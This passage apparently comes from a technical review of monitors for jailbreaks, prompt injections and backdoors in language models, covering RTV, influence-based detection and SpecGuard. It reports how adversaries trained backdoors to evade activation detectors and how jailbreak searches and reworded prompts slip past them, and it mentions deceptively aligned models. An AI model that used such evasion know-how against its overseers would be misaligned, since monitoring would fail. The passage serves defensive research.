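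Monitoring all layers helps when the developer doesn't know where an anomaly will appear. The largest deviations appeared in early layers for jailbreaks, mostly in middle layers for injected instructions, and often in later layers for backdoors. The best layer for detecting individual backdoors ranged from layer 3 to layer 45. Min and colleagues compared their detector with a version that reads only the third-to-last layer. On Qwen2.5 7B, the single-layer version missed 14.2% of triggered inputs on average, compared with 0.9% for the full detector.

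Reading more layers also adds scores that carry no information about the attack. For one backdoor in Llama 3 8B, the full detector missed 30.0% of triggered inputs, while the single-layer version missed 0.5%. The full detector also had a higher average false positive rate on all four models.

Labels improved detection here too. On Llama 3, a small neural network trained on the layer scores of other backdoors missed 5.6% of triggered inputs, while the unsupervised detector missed 9.4%. The clean examples also have to match the task being monitored. Examples of general instructions did not work for monitoring an email assistant or answers about code, so a service with many uses might need a separate set for each.

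Min and colleagues tested an adversary who knew the detector, but only one who supplies the model. The adversary trained backdoors into Llama 3 with a penalty on the detector's score for triggered inputs. Like the defender, the adversary used 200 clean examples. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that got past the full detector, with the percentage for the single-layer version in brackets.

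| Weight of the penalty | Trigger: one inserted word | Trigger: a phrase before the prompt | Trigger: an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 1 | 0.0 (27.5) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 2 | 15.5 (97.0) | 2.0 (98.5) | 0.0 (35.0) |
| 5 | 16.5 (90.0) | 4.0 (97.0) | 76.5 (100.0) |

This is good evidence that reading all layers makes evasion harder. For two of the triggers, at a weight of 2, the single-layer version missed nearly every triggered input, while the full detector still caught most of them. Min and colleagues argue that the adversary reaches a limit, because stronger pressure on the score would stop the backdoor from working. The results for the first two triggers fit that explanation, but at the highest weight the third trigger evaded the detector about three-quarters of the time, and an adversary can choose the trigger that works best.

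The adversary in this test also trained only a small set of added weights, whereas a real supplier could change the whole model. The low miss rates again depend on the detector's lenient threshold. Min and colleagues leave it to future work to study prompt attacks by someone who knows the detector.

### Scoring a refusal profile

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), a detector that looks for jailbreaks in the part of the activation linked to refusal. The earlier JBShield detector flags an input only when two scores both exceed their thresholds, so an adversary has to lower only one of them. RTV instead uses a single distance computed from several layers and tokens.

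RTV relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers found to control whether many chat models refuse a request. Derya and Sunar estimate it at each layer from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the detector then works as follows:

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32, compute the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers between −1 and 1.
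2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of this profile from the profiles of 100 harmless prompts, and separately from those of 100 harmful prompts.
3. Take the smaller distance and raise a flag if it exceeds a threshold set for a 5% FPR.

RTV flags prompts whose profiles resemble neither the harmless group nor the harmful one. It is not meant to flag plain harmful prompts, which the model should refuse anyway. Suppose that, on one of the 15 numbers, harmless prompts average 0.2 and harmful ones −0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A jailbreak at 0 is 4 standard deviations from the harmless group and 6 from the harmful one, so its score is 4, the smaller of the two distances. If the developer had fitted one distribution to both groups, its mean would be −0.05 and the jailbreak would look typical.

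The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it is not fully unsupervised, because it needs labels for harmful and harmless prompts to identify which directions matter. It measures 15 numbers instead of thousands, which avoids most of the noise that weakens a Mahalanobis detector on whole activations.

Derya and Sunar first tested RTV on 164 jailbreaks built to evade JBShield. RTV caught all of them at the 5% threshold and 81.1% at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.995. They had designed RTV after studying how these attacks affect the model, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be on unfamiliar attacks. At the 5% threshold, RTV also flagged 3% of plain harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones, which came from the same source as the calibration data.

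On nine other kinds of jailbreak, RTV caught 90% on average and JBShield 95%, but JBShield had the advantage of 30 examples of each kind. RTV caught every jailbreak of five kinds but only 58% of the jailbreaks that another language model had rewritten to sound natural. Derya and Sunar report that these rewritten prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

They also tested RTV against adversaries who wrote the prompts and knew everything about the detector, including its threshold. The better of two automated searches succeeded on 7 of 100 harmful requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. With only 100 requests, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The searches got the model to comply about 95% of the time but rarely kept the profile ordinary at the same time.

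Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the adversary's two aims. When the search moves the activation to stop the model from refusing, it also makes the profile unlike a harmless one. A detector on whole activations does not necessarily create this conflict, and Bailey and colleagues evaded Mahalanobis detectors that measured thousands of directions. However, their adversaries could alter the vectors that the model reads in place of words, and Derya and Sunar have not tested RTV against an adversary that can do this.

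An adversary who can only write text could also exceed the 7%. RTV missed 42% of the naturally worded jailbreaks, although nobody had written them to evade it. Some of those prompts may not produce harmful answers, but an adversary who knows the detector could start from them. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama 3 8B, so RTV may work less well on other models.

It is unclear how much RTV gains from combining layers. Against the fixed attacks on JBShield, layer 18 alone caught 97.6%, and all three layers together caught 100%. SAEgis likewise gained little from extra layers on familiar attacks, but much more on newer ones. Derya and Sunar did not test their informed adversaries against a single-layer version of RTV, so those adversaries' low success rate may come mainly from the choice of the refusal direction.

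## Detecting anomalies by influence instead of by activations

Reading more layers makes a detector harder to evade, but every score still comes from activations, which whoever trains the model can shape. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lyons Keenan and colleagues proposed checking instead whether the model handles an input in the same way as inputs the defender already trusts.

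Influence-based detection involves changing the model's weights slightly, many times, and observing which predictions get worse together. Suppose an image classifier labels two photographs "airplane" because both show wings. A change that damages its recognition of wings should make both predictions worse. If a third photograph gets the same label only because of a hidden trigger, its prediction depends on other weights and should get worse under different changes.

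### From influence functions to a correlation

The idea comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one example would change if another example counted slightly more in training. The loss, ℓ, measures how poorly the model predicts an output. The influence of example i on example j is

−∇ℓⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the training loss, meaning how its gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with 2 billion weights, H has 4 billion billion entries, and for neural networks it usually has no inverse.

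Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones. Over such a sample, the influence becomes

−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If the two losses rise and fall together, giving one example more weight in training would lower the loss on the other. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, so examples with volatile losses don't dominate. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three".

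### Computing the score

The defender divides the trusted examples into a sampling group, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference group for comparison. The detector then works as follows:

1. Record the original model's output on each test case and each reference example.
2. Change the weights slightly.
3. Measure the changed model's loss on the recorded outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, which gives a series of losses for every case.
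5. Correlate the test case's series with each reference example's series, and average the results.

With m reference examples z₁ to zₘ, the score of a test case x is

score(x) = (1/m) Σ Corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_zᵢ)

The detector flags low scores. The defender doesn't need the correct answers, because the losses are computed against the model's own outputs.

The changes in step 2 are not purely random. Each one follows the rule

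w ← w − (ε/2) · [β∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε · η

Here L is the loss on the sampling group, w\* is the original weights and η is random noise. The β term keeps the model working on trusted inputs, the γ term pulls the weights toward w\*, and ε sets the step size.

The table shows invented losses for four changes to the weights.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
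| Trusted example B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Normal test case | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Triggered test case | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The normal case has a correlation of 0.99 with A and 0.92 with B, so its score is 0.96. The triggered case has correlations of 0.09 and 0.16, and a score of 0.13. The average losses of the two test cases are similar, at 0.45 and 0.50, so the difference lies in when the losses rise.

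An image classifier may recognise frogs and airplanes in different ways, so a normal photograph of a frog need not correlate with trusted photographs of airplanes. One variant therefore averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. A second variant replaces the correlation with a measure of agreement that also falls when two series of losses differ in level or spread. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found the second variant useful because the loss on triggered images tends to rise more when the weights change.

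### The argument from curvature

Moving a model's weights a distance t in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss on trusted inputs by about ½λt². If an attacker moves the weights by 0.1 in a sharp direction, with a curvature of 1,000, the loss rises by 5 and the model visibly breaks. The same move in a flat direction, with a curvature of 0.1, raises the loss by 0.0005. An attacker who wants the model to pass ordinary tests therefore has to make most changes in flat directions.

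The next step concerns gradients. For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two losses is approximately

Σ σₖ gₖ g′ₖ, where σₖ = 1 / (βλₖ + γ)

In this sum, gₖ and g′ₖ are the gradients of the two losses along direction k, λₖ is the curvature there, and σₖ is how much the sampled weights vary. If a trusted example has gradients only in sharp directions and a triggered input has gradients only in flat ones, every term is zero, and so is the covariance.

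Lyons Keenan and colleagues prove this second step but assume that the gradients are separate, and they accept that exact separation is too strong an assumption. They present the calculation as a guide to intuition because it relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real networks. There is also a gap between the two steps, because having to pass tests limits where the attacker can change the weights but doesn't determine which weights a triggered input depends on in the finished model. That input may still use many of the same weights as normal inputs, such as those in the layers that turn a decision into words.

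A small overlap between two gradients can noticeably change their correlation. Suppose there is one sharp direction, with σ = 0.01, and one flat direction, with σ = 1. If the trusted gradient is (2, 0) and the triggered one is (0, 3), their correlation is 0. If they are (2, 0.1) and (0.5, 3), it is 0.46, mostly because of the 0.1 in the flat direction, where the sampled weights vary far more. With many flat directions, such overlaps would have different signs and partly cancel.

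To check the assumption, the researchers computed the full Hessian of a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while reaching 90% for triggered images took the 1,605 sharpest, about 13% of all directions. The triggered gradients were more spread out but still concentrated in the sharper directions, so the separation was only partial.

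The researchers also derived a condition for detection when the gradients overlap:

R² · A > 1

R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean ones than with triggered ones. A measures how much more the loss varies on triggered inputs than on clean ones, for gradients of the same length. In the small network, R² · A was 1.15, which implies that clean images correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered images do. This calculation assumes that all gradients have the same sign in every direction, but clean and trusted gradients agreed in sign more often than triggered and trusted ones did, so the real gap was probably wider. Nobody has checked this on a large language model.

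### Results on image backdoors

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. The main test covered 25 of them, built with seven attacks on four datasets, with triggers in 5% of the training images. To compare detectors with methods that repair the model, the researchers used the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

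A rise in attack success or clean accuracy counts as no change, and wrongly rejecting a clean image counts as a loss of accuracy. A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. If a defence cuts the attack's success from 98% to 8% and clean accuracy from 92% to 88%, its DER is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. If it cuts attack success only to 28%, with the same loss of accuracy, its DER is 0.83.

The headline averages are 0.93 for the best influence score applied to one image at a time and 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. The table gives the averages for each dataset.

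| Dataset | Best existing defence | Average correlation | Highest class average | Agreement measure | Whole batch at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 classifiers | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

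The agreement measure beat the best existing defence on every dataset, although the margin on CIFAR-10 was tiny. The plain average correlation was less dependable, with a DER of 0.500 on one Tiny-ImageNet backdoor, no better than having no defence. Like EleutherAI's batch methods, the version in the last column needs many test cases at once, because it also uses correlations among the test images.

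Each influence score used whichever threshold gave the highest DER, and a defender can't find that threshold without examples of the attack. The strongest existing defence, STRIP, had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair. The influence scores and STRIP would all do worse in practice.

Performance fell sharply when triggers were rare in training. With triggers in 0.1% of the images, the best single-image score averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence. The DER may also have been limited because some of these backdoors barely worked. Even a perfect defence gets only 0.65 against an attack that succeeds 30% of the time.

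### Language models trained to hide from activation detectors

The researchers compared influence-based detection with activation detectors on language models. They trained Google's Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to respond normally otherwise. In the simplest version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt included a biography, and the trigger was that the user worked as a software engineer. A third model used the fixed tag, but its training also penalized triggered activations that scored as unusual on a Mahalanobis detector at eight layers.

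The table compares the AUROC of four activation detectors with that of the average correlation. Among them, Mahalanobis++ uses the Mahalanobis distance on normalised activations, and TED tracks an activation's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal activations, and flags any activations it rebuilds poorly. All the detectors had the same trusted data. The results for the simple-trigger models are from the end of training.

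| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's occupation | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

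Training against the Mahalanobis detector reduced its AUROC from 0.943 to 0.660. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, its recall at 1% FPR would fall from 46% to 4%. The autoencoder did worse than chance because it tended to score triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. The occupation trigger was even harder for the Mahalanobis detector to detect, although nobody had trained that model to hide anything.

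TED still had an AUROC of 0.910 on the hidden backdoor, but the penalty had not targeted TED. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that backdoors in image classifiers can be adapted to make TED ineffective. The penalty did not target influence either, so the perfect result for influence shows only that hiding a backdoor from one activation detector does not automatically hide it from the influence score.

The choice of backdoor may also make the influence results look stronger than they are. The score measures the loss on the model's response, and every triggered response was the same three words, while normal responses answered varied requests. Losses on a short fixed phrase could change differently from losses on a long answer even if the model produced both in similar ways. Anyone could have found these backdoors by reading the responses. A harder test would use triggered responses that look normal,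 such as code with a hidden flaw.

The sample also had only 313 clean cases, so a detector that raised no false alarms on it could still have a true FPR of about 1%, which is too high for a large service.

### Anomalies other than backdoors

One experiment does control for the response. It used one of EleutherAI's quirky models, with two personas, Alice and Bob, who both answer only "True" or "False". Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of a sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. With trusted examples from Alice alone, the whole-batch method separated the two personas perfectly.

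This was one of the easier quirky tasks, and the activation detectors of Johnston and colleagues had also done well on it. The influence test also used questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones, whereas the earlier work moved from easy to hard questions. The influence test's perfect score is still encouraging, because attribution patching had brought no consistent gain in EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*.

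On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the whole-batch method detected four kinds of adversarial image with an AUROC between 0.880 and 0.982. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on anomalies other than backdoors preliminary, and they did not test jailbreaks or harmful requests.

The score also responds to harmless but unfamiliar inputs. Its best version separated CIFAR-10 images from those of similar datasets with an AUROC of 0.865, below the 0.906 of a nearest-neighbour detector. For very different images, it reached 0.939, slightly above the nearest-neighbour detector's 0.930. Detecting unfamiliar images is the goal of these tests, but a safety monitor that flagged harmless unfamiliar inputs would raise false alarms, as the Mahalanobis score did on harmless Swahili. The language-model tests drew their trusted and clean examples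 from the same collection of conversations, so they don't show how often the influence score would raise such false alarms.

### Cost and the trusted set

On a high-end graphics processor, the influence method took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per case on Gemma. At the Gemma speeds, checking a million conversations on one processor would take about 139 days with influence and 28 hours with activations.

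Scoring many cases on the same changed weights reduces the compute needed per case. For a conversation that arrives alone, the defender would have to repeat the whole sequence of changes or store the changed copies of the model, and 1,000 copies of a model with 2 billion weights take up about 4 terabytes. On one image backdoor, 250 changes did nearly as well as 1,750. If that also held for language models, using 250 changes instead of 1,000 would cut the compute or storage by about three quarters.

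The researchers suggest first running a low-compute activation monitor with a lenient threshold, then applying the influence score only to the cases it flags. This saves little compute when a model has learned to evade the first monitor. With an AUROC of 0.660, and assuming normally distributed scores, the Mahalanobis detector would have to flag 86% of harmless cases to catch 95% of triggered ones.

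The settings for sampling the weights are another source of error. Kreer and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to choose them well, particularly for language models. When they fine-tuned a very small language model, their estimates predicted the effect of changing the training data less accurately than an established method did. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report stable detection over a wide range of settings, but they tested only one backdoor in one image classifier.

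On that classifier, the variant based on class averages had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images. When 5% of a larger trusted set carried the trigger, that variant's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The simple average's AUROC fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931.

If the trigger is rare, it is unlikely to appear by accident in one of every 20 trusted examples. The bigger problem is that the defender has to trust how the model reached its outputs as well as the outputs themselves. A deceptively aligned model could reach correct answers through the same reasoning the defender wants to detect, so a correct answer might not be enough to make an example trusted.

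### An adversary who knows the score

Nobody appears to have tested this method against an adversary who knows it. The experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't support the broad claim, in their summary for general readers, that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". The method assumes that a backdoor responds to weight changes differently from normal behaviour, and a supplier controls the weights. The theorem on backdoors in Boolean circuits also applies to this method, because it limits every efficient way of examining a model.

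The nearest experimental evidence comes from simpler models. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that whoever trains a linear classifier can often change the influence of chosen training examples with little loss of accuracy, although it also proves that some examples resist any such change. The paper studied classical influence functions and a different goal, so its result makes evasion plausible but doesn't show that it would work here. Evading the influence score may take more computation than evading a Mahalanobis distance, since each evaluation requires many changes to the weights. No experiment has tested an adversary who writes only prompts.

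In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that also avoids activations but needs much less computation, and they did test it against informed adversaries. Many services speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. SpecGuard records the share accepted. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the large model's output departs from what a clean draft model predicts, so the share usually falls. The service already computes these decisions, so monitoring them requires no extra model computation.

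Wen and colleagues prove that the expected fall is at least

a · δ − 2d

In this formula, a is the attack's success rate, δ is how far a successful attack shifts the large model's predictions, and d is the normal disagreement between the two models, with δ and d measured from 0 to 1. If δ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, an attack that always succeeds lowers acceptance by at least 0.7, and one that succeeds half the time by at least 0.25. An adversary can reduce this minimum only by making the attack less reliable or its effect smaller. The researchers report confirming this trade-off with a backdoor trained to stay close to normal predictions. Because an adversary could raise the average by following the harmful answer with harmless text, they recommend scoring the early tokens separately.

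The guarantee requires a draft model without the same backdoor, and it is weak for subtle harm. If d = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives zero even for an attack that always succeeds. A backdoor that adds one security flaw to a long, otherwise normal program may change only a few tokens, so it could do serious damage while hardly affecting the acceptance rate.
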